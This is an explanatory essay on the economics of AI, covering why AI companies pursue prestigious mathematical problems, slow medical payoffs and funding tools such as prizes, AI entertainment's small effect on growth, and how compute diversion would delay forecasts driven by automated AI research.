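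Software verification, which means proving mathematically that a program can't fail in certain ways, has more obvious practical value. It used to take experts years. In October Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the free code that other programs are built from. Everyone who uses those libraries benefits and nobody has to pay, so economists expect companies to neglect this kind of work. However, the project is also a good advertisement for the coding tools Anthropic sells.

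All this is strong evidence that AI companies will work on some problems without a paying customer, but much weaker evidence that markets pay enough for work on hard problems, because the projects cost so little. A $9 million project would have taken about a thousandth of OpenAI's estimated 2025 spending on computing.

The benefits of solving these problems may also be smaller than their fame suggests. Mathematicians value a proof partly for the methods it teaches them. Alpöge tried to turn the Riemann proof into ordinary mathematical writing, but the result ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

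### Why companies worked on them

AI researchers admire people who are good at mathematics, and many once competed in mathematics contests. The blog post *Who is AI For?*, by someone who works in the field, argues that developers test models on contests because doing well on them is high status, even though most people don't care. It quotes a complaint about Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known AI test with about 3,000 questions, of which more than 1,200 are on mathematics and 16 are on history.

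Mathematics is also useful for training models. A proof checker can mark a million of a model's attempts without a person reading any of them, but nobody can mark a million essays on the causes of the First World War as reliably. If the reasoning a model learns from proofs also helps it write software, then work on mathematics is partly research for a product that sells very well. *Who is AI For?* accepts that skills carry over from mathematics and code to other subjects, but doubts that training on them was the only way to build a capable model.

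Some founders have wanted to solve scientific problems from the start. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used to work in biology and neuroscience. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), an essay on what AI could achieve, he put biology and physical health first among the five areas that excited him most. But he also wrote that powerful market forces drive the development of AI and many of its benefits, so he didn't expect either to depend mainly on good intentions.

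Public image is another motive for AI companies to work on hard problems. Many Americans blame these companies for higher electricity bills and fear for their jobs. The companies also want investors. In August 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic was trying to reassure investors by talking about a bigger push into health care and biology. Bettelheim (2026), in *AI giants lean into health care to stall public backlash*, quotes Lloyd Price, an adviser on health-technology deals, who called such moves "a bit of a hearts-and-minds play".

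Prestige and checkable answers together best explain the choice of problems. Founders' hopes for medicine don't explain why a company would work on the matrix exponent before malaria. Publicity can explain the choice of a famous problem like the Riemann hypothesis, but not a result that OpenAI didn't notice. That result looks like pure technology push, since the model could prove it and happened to need it.

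These motives have limits. A company may spend a few million dollars on a theorem for prestige, but it is much less likely to spend several hundred million on clinical trials for the same reason. And if a model learns best from problems with quick, certain answers, companies will have less reason to train it on questions that take ten years to settle.

### Medicine has money but slow trials

Governments, insurers and patients spend enormous sums on medical treatment, and drug companies will pay for help finding successful drugs. Bettelheim reports that Nvidia and the drug company Eli Lilly are building a $1 billion laboratory for drug discovery in San Francisco. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind, recently raised $2.1 billion and is working with Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson. Amodei said in August that he hoped for "early glimmers" of results within months and incredible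 ones within years.

AlphaFold shows how much AI can do when the problem suits it. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* describes how, in July 2021, DeepMind released predicted shapes for every protein in the human body. Researchers had needed about 50 years to work out half as much by hand, and a few proteins could take up most of a student's doctorate.

But knowing a protein's shape is only an early step toward a drug. Price said people in the industry keep asking him for an AI breakthrough that led directly to a new drug. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's essay, argues that many of the limits on biology's speed are physical and not computational. Cells take time to grow, and biologists lack the high-quality data that a very capable AI would need. Amodei also acknowledges that organisms and clinical trials are slow, so the disagreement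 is mostly about how much a better AI could get around these limits.

OpenAI has published more hopeful examples, including a man with a rare and apparently terminal cancer who used ChatGPT to identify experimental treatments. Cases like his show that AI can help someone find a treatment that already exists. But OpenAI chose the examples, so we can't infer from them how often this happens.

Suppose finding a promising drug takes four years, and testing and approval take another eight. If AI cuts the first stage to one year, the total falls from 12 years to nine, a drop of only 25%. AI could save more by choosing better drugs to test. According to ITIF, 13.8% of drugs that enter clinical trials win US approval, so companies have to test about seven for each approval. If AI doubled that rate, they would have to test fewer than four.

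There are already signs of a queue of ideas waiting to be tested. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who thought that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers, some of whom work at Google, concluded that when the earlier stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing. A longer list of ideas can help, because a scientist can pick the best ones. But the benefit depends on how well she picks, and she can still run only as many experiments as before.

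Demand in medicine can also pull AI toward things other than cures. Hospitals buy AI "scribes" that write up appointments. Bettelheim reports that these scribes have helped make health care more expensive because they record more of the care that doctors provide. And if companies use AI to develop the drugs that pay best, they will still have a reason to prefer treating late-stage cancer to preventing cancer.

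Some obstacles to work on hard problems are not financial. Anthropic strictly limited how its Claude Fable 5 model answers questions about biology after concluding that the model could significantly help someone trying to do harm. These limits may also slow some legitimate researchers.

### Ways to pay for hard problems

In the invented example, the prevention project was worth $32 million less to the company than the app. A government could close that gap with a $32 million grant at the start, or with a prize of about $415 million if the method works. The prize must be larger because the company has only a 20% chance of winning it, must wait ten years for it, and discounts future income at 10% a year.

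A prize costs nothing if the research fails, and officials don't have to guess which team will succeed. But it can be an expensive way to pay for slow research, because companies have to fund the work until the prize is paid, and governments can usually borrow more cheaply than companies can raise money. If this government discounts the future at 3% a year, the expected cost of the prize is about $62 million in today's money, nearly twice the cost of the grant. The grant is the better choice only if officials are reasonably good at choosing projects.

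The Clay prizes are weak evidence for either side. Clay announced them in 2000, but AI companies claimed results on two of the problems only when their models became good enough. By then, at least one company had spent more than the $1 million prize. Large prizes for cures might work better, because $415 million would matter more to a drug company than $1 million does to OpenAI.

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, at an agreed price. It gives a company a market where patients have little money. The best evidence that this can work comes from American vaccine policy. Acemoglu and Linn describe a 2004 study by Amy Finkelstein of three changes that made certain vaccines more profitable. Two were a 1991 recommendation that all babies be vaccinated against hepatitis B and Medicare's 1993 decision to pay for flu vaccinations. Companies responded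 by running significantly more clinical trials of new vaccines for those diseases.

Both promised more sales to a successful product, though neither was a purchase commitment in the strict sense. Donors did make one in 2009, when they set aside $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines in poor countries. Those vaccines were already well advanced, so the scheme is better evidence about getting a vaccine to patients than about getting companies to invent one.

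If AI made research cheaper, purchase commitments would be more useful, because a smaller commitment would be enough to make a project worthwhile. Buyers would still have to describe in advance what they want, which is fairly easy for a malaria vaccine, but nobody in 2000 could have written a good contract for AlphaFold.

Governments can also give scientists computing power, which would help most where a lack of it is the main obstacle. It might do little for a biologist who can get a useful analysis from AI agents for a few thousand dollars but then needs a year of laboratory work to test it. Public money for trials and shared data has a better record in medicine. Budish and colleagues found that all six drugs approved to prevent cancer relied on either publicly funded trials or surrogate endpoints.

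How governments give out the money also matters. Acemoglu cites a study of American defence research which found that traditional contracts had become less effective over time, while more open-ended support for new areas produced more successful innovations. A public computing programme would probably do better if scientists could propose their own projects.

Another approach is to reduce the delay. Regulators could accept surrogate endpoints, such as blood test results, for more diseases, which would bring treatments to patients sooner and make them more profitable to develop. But a drug can improve a blood test result without helping anyone live longer. Legislators could also start a drug's patent term when it goes on sale. Budish and colleagues are less sure about this change because they couldn't tell how much of the gap was due to patents, and it wouldn't help if the real problem is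 impatient managers.

Finally, a company can promise to serve the public. OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which combine profit with a social purpose. Anthropic also has a trust meant to protect its long-term mission. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares them with Google, an ordinary company, and concludes that all three put their financial interest first whenever it conflicts with the public interest. AI is so expensive that they have to keep investors happy. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

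Google had no special legal structure when it paid for AlphaFold, so a company's legal form seems to matter less than whether it has spare money and managers who want to spend it on science. OpenAI and Anthropic have less to spare while they are losing money, whatever their founding documents require.

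## Would heavy use of AI for entertainment slow economic growth?

Heavy use of AI for entertainment would probably not slow economic growth by much. Better or cheaper entertainment raises productivity, but only slightly, because people spend a small part of their money on it. Entertainment slows growth only if it draws away something that growth needs, such as working hours or researchers. One economic model implies that free entertainment has done this on a large scale since 1950, but direct evidence on video games suggests a much smaller effect. GDP also leaves out most of the enjoyment people get from free products.

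### Why cheaper entertainment adds so little

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten worked out how much a productivity gain in one industry adds to the productivity of the whole economy. According to Hulten's theorem, for small changes in a competitive economy:

rise in total factor productivity ≈ (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × rise in the industry's own productivity

The average American household spends a little under 5% of its budget on entertainment, a category that includes toys, pets, tickets and streaming. Household spending is about two-thirds of GDP, so entertainment is roughly 3% of the economy. If AI made the whole industry 10% more productive, total productivity would rise by 0.03 × 10%, or 0.3%. The same improvement in health care, which is about 18% of the economy, would raise it by 1.8%.

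For large changes the theorem is only a rough guide, because an industry's share of spending changes as its costs fall. Suppose AI cuts the cost of all entertainment by 90% and people go on consuming the same amount. The economy can then use the money it saves for other things. Further cuts of 90% save less and less:

| | Cost of entertainment, as a share of today's GDP | Newly saved |
|---|---|---|
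| Today | 3% | – |
| After one cut of 90% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| After a second | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| After a third | 0.003% | 0.027% |

However many cuts follow, all of them together can never save more than 3%. If the first cut took ten years, it would add just under 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, and then the boost would nearly disappear. Even this estimate is too high, because entertainment spending includes things that AI can't make much cheaper, such as football stadiums and dogs.

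The gain would be larger if people consumed more as prices fell. If they bought ten times as much entertainment after each 90% price cut, it would still be 3% of spending, and each cut would add about 7% to productivity (0.03 × ln 10). But few people have time for ten times as much entertainment.

The same arithmetic limits the gains from AI at work. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) reports that Acemoglu used Hulten's theorem to estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity by less than 0.66% over ten years. The estimate is deliberately cautious and depends on how many tasks AI can do. Paid work as a whole is far larger than entertainment, so the limit on gains could be much higher if AI can do most of it.

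Hulten's theorem also takes each industry's productivity gain as given, so it doesn't account for where the gain came from or what else it made possible. An estimate based on the theorem would have left out the most important effect of video games on the economy, which was to fund the development of chips that researchers later used for AI.

### A fixed number of leisure hours

Americans aged 15 and over spent an average of 5.16 hours a day on leisure and sports in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They slept for about nine hours, so leisure already took up about a third of their waking time. PPC Land's *VAB finds video holds 51% of US leisure time*, citing a trade body's analysis of the same survey, reports that they spent 2 hours and 37 minutes a day watching video, 35 minutes socialising and 24 minutes playing games.

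Someone who starts spending an hour each evening with an AI character has to give up an hour of something else, and television is the easiest thing to cut. Young American men made a similar switch when they took up video games. Kimbrough (2019), in *Xboxes and Ex-workers?*, found that men aged 21 to 30 played games for 2.3 hours a week in 2003–2005 and 4.0 hours in 2015–2017. But their total time on games, television, films and streaming fell slightly, because they watched less.

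When AI entertainment replaces other entertainment, much of its revenue is money that would otherwise have gone to studios and streaming services. That may be excellent business for an AI company, but it adds little to the economy. The time survey could miss some AI use because it records only a person's main activity. If someone chats with an AI character while the television is on, the survey may count the whole evening as television.

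### Rachel's model of free leisure products

Entertainment could also take time from work. Rachel (2022), in *Leisure-Enhancing Technological Change*, models an economy in which companies invent free products, such as television channels and social media, to capture people's time and attention. These companies make money by helping other firms advertise.

In the simplest version of the model, people enjoy leisure more when they have more free products to enjoy it with. They choose their working hours so that the last hour of work is worth as much to them as an hour of leisure. Once there are enough free products to draw people away from work at all, this gives:

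hours worked = *k* ÷ *M*^*ζ*

*M* is the number of free leisure products, *ζ* (zeta) is how strongly they add to the appeal of free time, and *k* is constant in the long run. Rachel sets *ζ* at 0.33. With that value, 10% more products would reduce working hours by about 3%, such as from 40 hours a week to 38.8.

The damage to growth comes from research. New ideas in the model depend on the hours that researchers work, and researchers enjoy free entertainment as much as anyone else. Some of them also move from ordinary research, which improves goods and services, to inventing more leisure products, because advertising money now pays for it. In the long run, the growth rate of ordinary technology is:

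*n* ÷ (1 − *φ* + *ζ*)

Here *n* is population growth and *φ* (phi) measures how much existing knowledge helps people find new ideas. Rachel sets these at 1% and 0.5. Without leisure products, *ζ* drops out and technology grows by 1% ÷ 0.5, or 2% a year. With them, it grows by 1% ÷ 0.83, or 1.2% a year.

People also work about 0.4% less each year, so consumption per person grows by 0.8% a year, compared with 2% without leisure products. After fifty years, people would consume about 1.5 times as much as at the start, instead of 2.7 times. They would also have a lot more free time and better leisure products to use in it.

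An industry this small can have such a large effect because one television programme or social network can occupy millions of people at once. In the model, producing all the free leisure products costs less than 1% of GDP. Hulten's theorem would therefore give them almost no weight, but it measures only the gain from making an industry more productive and leaves out the effect of its customers working fewer hours.

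In what he calls an illustrative exercise, Rachel calculates that free leisure products could account for about half of the slowdown in ordinary productivity growth since 1950, or 0.8 percentage points. He chose *ζ* so that the model would reproduce the whole long-run fall in working hours. This assumes that free entertainment caused the fall, so the result can't be evidence that it did. Rising incomes also lead people to work less. Rachel cites a study which found that leisure technology explained only about 7% of the change in how people used their time between 1900 and 1950.

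The model also implies that the share of resources going to research should have fallen, but it has risen. Rachel acknowledges this and suggests that other changes, such as globalisation, may have hidden the effect.

Some independent evidence supports the link between entertainment and hours worked. Marginal Revolution's *The price of leisure and the demand to work* (2023) quotes a paper by Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel, who found that falling recreation prices could explain much of the decline in hours worked across rich countries. That estimate also comes from fitting a model to national data, so it can't rule out other causes of the decline.

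In a March 2022 version of the paper, Rachel concluded that the harm to productivity outweighed the enjoyment of free products and left societies "persistently worse-off". The summary of the November version doesn't include this conclusion. There, Rachel argues only that the amount of research on leisure products is inefficient, because companies respond to what advertisers will pay rather than to how much people enjoy the products.

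### Video games and young men's working hours

The most careful attempt to measure how better entertainment affects work concerns American men in their twenties. Their working hours fell by 4.5% between 2004–2007 and 2014–2017, compared with 1.5% for men aged 31 to 55. Over the same period, their time on games and other leisure computing rose by 60%, or 2.7 hours a week.

Better games might have drawn young men away from work, or young men might have lost work and filled the time with games. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2021), in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, tried to separate these explanations using time diaries. They first estimated how young men use extra free time by comparing groups whose leisure changed by different amounts, for example because the 2008 recession hit some states and industries harder than others. When young men's leisure rose by 1%, their computer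 time rose by about 2.5%. The researchers call such an activity a "leisure luxury", because people don't tire of it quickly and spend a larger share of their free time on it as that time increases.

The researchers then used time spent sleeping, eating and washing as a baseline, assuming that the ways people do these things had not improved much. That time rose by 6.7%, and the earlier estimates implied that computer time would have risen 3.3 times as fast, or by 22%, if computers and games had not improved. It actually rose by 60%, so they attributed the other 38 percentage points to better technology.

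They calculate that this improvement raised the value of an extra hour of leisure by 2.5%, which affects the choice of how much to work much as a 2.5% pay cut would. Other studies suggest that a 1% pay cut reduces hours by about 0.86%, so the improvement should have reduced young men's hours by about 2.2%. This is nearly half of the total fall and nearly three-quarters of the gap between younger and older men. Given the margin of error, the reduction could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 4%. The estimated reduction was 0.8% for women in their twenties and zero for older men.

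Even if these figures are right, the effect on the whole economy is small. If men in their twenties do about a tenth of all paid work, a 2.2% fall in their hours reduces the total by about 0.2% over ten years. In Rachel's model, free leisure products reduce everyone's hours by about 4% every ten years. The comparison isn't exact, because Aguiar and colleagues studied only games and computers, while television and streaming also improved. But the gap is so wide that the model's estimate is very probably too high.

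The video-game estimate may be too high. Abraham and Kearney (2020) object that it depends on many modelling assumptions that nobody can check. Better games reached the whole country at about the same time, so there was no comparison group of similar young men without them. Older men could buy the same games but didn't change their behaviour in the same way. Abraham and Kearney suggest that it may instead have become more acceptable for a young man to be out of work and living with his parents. Among young men without jobs, the share living with a parent or close relative rose from 46% in 2000–2003 to 67% in 2012–2015.

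Kimbrough's figures fit this explanation fairly well. Young men who lived with their parents increased their gaming from about two hours a week to more than six, while those who lived elsewhere stayed under three. Men who had just left a job didn't play significantly more than men who still had one, which we would not expect if games had tempted them to leave. He thinks weaker demand for workers is the more likely reason young men worked less. His paper is a preliminary draft, though. Living with parents could also be part of how games reduce work, because it lets a young man afford to play instead of working.

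The way jobless young men spent the rest of their time also makes it hard to blame games alone. Manhattan Institute's *More Gaming Doesn’t Mean Less Work* uses figures from an earlier version of the research by Aguiar and colleagues. Young men without jobs played games for 2.5 hours a week more than before, but they also spent 4.7 more hours on education and looking for work, and their total leisure fell by 4.8 hours. The Week's *The great video game scare of 2017* adds that the share of young men in work fell by about ten percentage points in the United States between 2000 and 2016 but rose slightly in Japan, where games are also popular. This is weak evidence because Japan differs from America in many ways, but it does show that young men can have good video games and keep working.

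Young men's working hours fell by about 10% during the recession. By Aguiar and colleagues' method, better gaming technology explains only about a tenth of that drop. The method leaves out habit, because their data couldn't show whether playing a lot one year makes someone want to play more the next.

### What GDP leaves out

Suppose a woman cancels a $20-a-month streaming service because she prefers the stories a free AI app makes up for her. She spends $240 less a year on entertainment and enjoys it more. If she spends the $240 on something else, GDP recovers. If she works a little less because she needs less money, GDP stays lower, but she is still better off.

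Statisticians count an advertising-funded app roughly as they would an advertising agency. The app's adverts are a cost to the firms that buy them, and its free stories don't appear in GDP. Rachel argues that this is a small error if GDP is supposed to measure production, because the stories cost so little to make. But GDP becomes a less reliable measure of how well off people are as they spend more time on free products. An economy that used AI mostly for entertainment could therefore have weak growth while people's lives improved.

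Economists try to measure what GDP misses by estimating consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked each American user in their study whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value of a month's access.

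| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of a month's access | $98 | $124.50 |
| Value to the middle user | about $3 | about $11 |
| American adult users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total surplus a year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

At $124.50 a month for each of 115.3 million users, generative AI's value to its users in 2026 comes to about $172 billion. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the annual figure at $183 billion by July 2026, up $67 billion in a year, though the value per user had fallen slightly since March. That increase equals about 0.2% of American GDP, which is a little over $30 trillion, so counting it would have made growth look only slightly better.

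An earlier estimate of $97 billion for 2024 used the same $98 a month with fewer users. Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), compare the $97 billion with about $7 billion of American revenue from generative AI. Users were getting most of the benefit, as they usually do with new technologies.

These totals depend heavily on the few users who value AI most. In the March 2026 survey, 12% of users would not give up AI even for $500. They account for at least $60 of the $124.50 average (0.12 × $500). If every user valued AI the same as the median user does, the total would be about $16 billion. In slides on the 2024 estimate, Collis shows that 44% of users would have given up AI for a month for $1.

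The survey questions were also hypothetical, so people could name any price without actually having to give up their chatbot. The researchers think this bias is probably similar in each survey, which would make the estimated growth more reliable than the estimated level. They also note that the estimate could be too low because it caps the value for each person at $500 a month.

Little of this $172 billion surplus seems to come from entertainment. Frequent users valued AI most, and people who used it at work valued it more than those who didn't. People who used it for technical help, information or practical guidance also gave higher values, but those who used it for images and other media did not. The main exception is that people who used it for self-expression, which can include play, also gave higher values.

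### When people want a product but wish it didn't exist

People can demand a lot of money to give something up without being glad it exists. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment, with real money at stake, on more than 1,000 American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. On average, students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks, and $47 to leave Instagram, if everyone else stayed. By the usual measure, both platforms made them better off.

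The researchers then asked students to suppose that all the participants at their university would leave the platform at the same time. In that case, students would pay an average of $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave TikTok and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. About 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. They used it largely because it was unpleasant to be the only one who didn't.

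Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked the first kind of question about AI, because someone deciding whether to give up ChatGPT for a month would assume that classmates and colleagues were keeping it. Nearly half of respondents used AI for work, so part of the $172 billion could reflect a fear of falling behind. The survey can't separate that fear from a real improvement in people's lives.

The risk that AI entertainment becomes a collective trap depends on the product. If someone spends his evenings in a private AI-generated story, his friends lose nothing by not joining in. A feed of AI-made videos that everyone at school discusses the next day would be much more like TikTok. Sora was an attempt at something like this.

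A product people use alone can also leave them worse off if they use it on impulse, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Asking people how much money they would accept to give up the product doesn't reliably show whether this is happening, because someone who can't stop using it might ask for a lot.

### How much of this applies to AI?

Economists have good evidence that earlier media changed how people spent their free time. By the mid-1960s Americans watched an average of an hour and a half of television a day, and a study of Germany found that the arrival of the internet also affected leisure time. The evidence that better entertainment reduces working hours is weaker and mainly concerns one group of young men. The large effect on growth comes from a model. Researchers have not yet measured what people give up to spend time with AI entertainment, so applying any of these effects to it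 is extrapolation.

AI entertainment could draw more time from work than games did. A game eventually runs out of new levels, but a model can keep extending a story based on one person's interests. If people tire of it even more slowly than they tire of games, it would be a stronger leisure luxury and, by the reasoning of Aguiar and colleagues, would reduce work hours more. Researchers could test this with time diaries if the diaries recorded AI use separately.

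But AI can also make work more attractive. When a tool lets someone earn more in an hour, they give up more pay by taking that hour off. The Noosphere's *Time Doesn’t Trickle Down Either* describes a 2025 study which found that people in occupations more exposed to generative AI were working longer and had less leisure. The study concerns AI at work, so it doesn't show what a better chatbot companion would do, but it does suggest that AI's overall effect on hours could be the opposite of television's in Rachel's model.

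The biggest difference is in research. In Rachel's model, technology advances more slowly because people spend fewer hours finding new ideas. But AI agents already do a growing share of research, and they don't spend time on entertainment. As their share grows, technological progress depends less on how many hours people spend on entertainment and more on how much computing power entertainment uses.

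## How much does the mix of uses change forecasts of transformative impact?

If transformative impact comes mainly from AI speeding up its own development, heavy use of AI for entertainment would probably delay that impact by only a few months. The delay could be years if entertainment made the industry's total compute grow more slowly. Forecasts in which the impact comes from AI doing ordinary jobs across the economy depend more on what people use it for, while forecasts of slow or small gains hardly change.

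### The research feedback loop

AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this could, with enough compute, lead to a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. This is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says it hasn't happened yet and may never happen.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the process with a simple model. A new AI system's ability depends on how much compute the company trains it with and how efficiently the company's methods use that compute:

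*E* = *A* × *C*

*C* is training compute, *A* is the efficiency of the methods, and *E* is effective compute. If someone finds a way to train an equally good model with half the compute, *A* doubles.

Finding such improvements takes research labour and experiments. Cotra assumes for simplicity that the two matter equally, which gives:

pace of improvement in *A* = *k* × √(*L* × *X*)

*L* is human and AI research labour, *X* is the compute for experiments, and *k* measures how easy improvements are to find. Better models add to *L*, so *A* improves faster and the next model is better still. But if the number of processors for experiments stays the same, four times the labour only doubles the pace.

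Improvements also get harder to find, so *k* falls over time. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe the balance with *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, the hardware stays the same, and efficiency has just taken six months to double. If *r* is 1.2, the next doubling takes about 5.3 months and later ones are even faster. If *r* is 0.8, the next takes about 7.1 months and progress keeps slowing. Eth and Davidson think *r* is probably above 1, but the evidence is thin.

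None of these formulas include the number of people using AI or what they use it for. A company needs enough money to buy *C* and *X*, but that money could come from banks, gamers or investors. The company could run the whole loop with a model the public never sees.

### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Anthropic says Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, adds that Claude took part in more than 90% of the research but did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

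These figures come from the company itself, which used its own models to rate the work. They also measure who leads the work, not how fast it goes. If AI finished 26% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to try to measure directly how fast Anthropic was improving its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that the models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

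The estimate is uncertain, and outsiders have to take a lot on trust. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. METR also says, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump and otherwise steady progress.

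If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. When better methods supply half to two-thirds of the growth in effective compute, as Cotra's calculation assumes they normally do, and more training compute supplies the rest, methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double overall progress without buying compute any faster. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. In the formula, the pace of improvement rises with the square root of research labour, so labour would have to speed up 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 times because the company has already used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

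Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up of research labour would be enough to double overall progress, while an earlier Anthropic estimate it describes implied that this would take about a fortyfold speed-up. These estimates are too far apart for us to reliably work out the pace of progress from how productive the staff feel.

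OpenAI reports a similar change in how its researchers work. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still choose OpenAI's research priorities and judge the results, and the company expects bottlenecks to make overall progress slower than the growth in code and experiments suggests.

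### Forecasts based on automated AI research

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) gave an early estimate of how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to all of them. The middle estimate was about three years. In its model of the loop, investment grows faster once people see how valuable AI could be, and AI then helps to improve chips and software. An entertainment-heavy market could have delayed that surge of investment, but the surge has already begun.

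*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, puts even more weight on research inside one company. The fictional company, OpenBrain, trains its models to be good at AI research and keeps one of the best for its own use. How the public uses chatbots has little effect on the plot, except that sales help pay for data centres.

The AI 2027 team's forecasts have moved a lot during 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for the arrival of an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher", which would make human researchers unnecessary to such a company,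 would arrive before 2029.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that after METR's assessment, all the forecasters on their team concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They calculate that AI is already making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of their scenario. The 2027 forecast relies heavily on one assessment of one company, so another assessment could move it again.

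In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use AI companies' revenue as one way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. This method makes sense while customers pay mostly for work, but it would be less reliable in an entertainment-heavy market. If a hit video app doubled revenue, the method would bring the forecast forward even though AI had become no better at programming. Their preferred method looks at how much AI speeds up programmers, so it doesn't have this problem.

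Entertainment would change this group of forecasts if it took a lot of compute from research or reduced the money available to buy more compute. Both effects can be roughly estimated.

### How long would diverting compute delay research?

Suppose that a company's research compute starts at *C*₀ and grows *g*-fold each year, so that after *t* years it has *C*₀*g*^*t*. If the company diverts a fixed share *d* to entertainment, it has only (1 − *d*)*C*₀*g*^*t* left for research. To find the delay, we need the extra time, Δ, that the smaller amount takes to reach the same level:

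(1 − *d*) × *g*^Δ = 1

Δ = −ln(1 − *d*) ÷ ln(*g*)

If *g* is 4 and the company diverts half, research is left with half as much compute. Compute that grows fourfold in a year doubles in six months, so the delay is six months. The last row of this table shows how long compute takes to grow a thousandfold if the company diverts nothing:

| | *g* = 2 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay if it diverts 10% | 1.8 months | 1.2 months | 0.9 months |
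| Delay if it diverts 25% | 5 months | 3.1 months | 2.5 months |
| Delay if it diverts 50% | 12 months | 7.6 months | 6 months |
| Delay if it diverts 90% | 40 months | 25 months | 20 months |
| Time to grow a thousandfold | 10 years | 6.3 years | 5 years |

Slower growth matters far more than diversion. At fourfold annual growth, a company that diverts half its compute reaches the thousandfold level after five and a half years. If growth falls to twofold a year, reaching that level takes ten years even without diversion.

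The best current value for *g* is probably between about 2.7 and 4. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the power it uses, grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and newer chips do more with the same power. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026. If a dollar bought 35% more computing than a year earlier, which is close to the long-run trend, the computing Nvidia sold grew about 2.7-fold. Only the first of these figures is about training models, and none measures research compute as a whole.

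Entertainment currently takes far less than half of compute. Role-play made up roughly a sixth of tokens on OpenRouter in late 2025. Even if entertainment took that share of the compute that would otherwise go to research, the delay would be two months at threefold annual growth. Generated video could raise entertainment's share.

Even with the feedback loop, a company that diverts half its compute at *g* = 4 should never be more than six months behind where it would have been, as long as its total compute keeps growing at the same rate. Having less compute does slow the discovery of new methods. In Cotra's formula, halving the compute for experiments slows the improvement of *A* by 29%, and the loss could be as much as 50% because AI researchers run on compute too. But the company keeps everything it has already discovered, so diverting the compute is like going back to the hardware of six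 months ago while keeping today's methods.

That condition is the calculation's biggest limitation, because slower progress could mean fewer customers and less money for processors. The share diverted might also keep rising, which would slow the growth of research compute instead of delaying it once, as a fixed share would. For example, if total compute grows fourfold a year but the share left for research halves every year, research compute only doubles each year.

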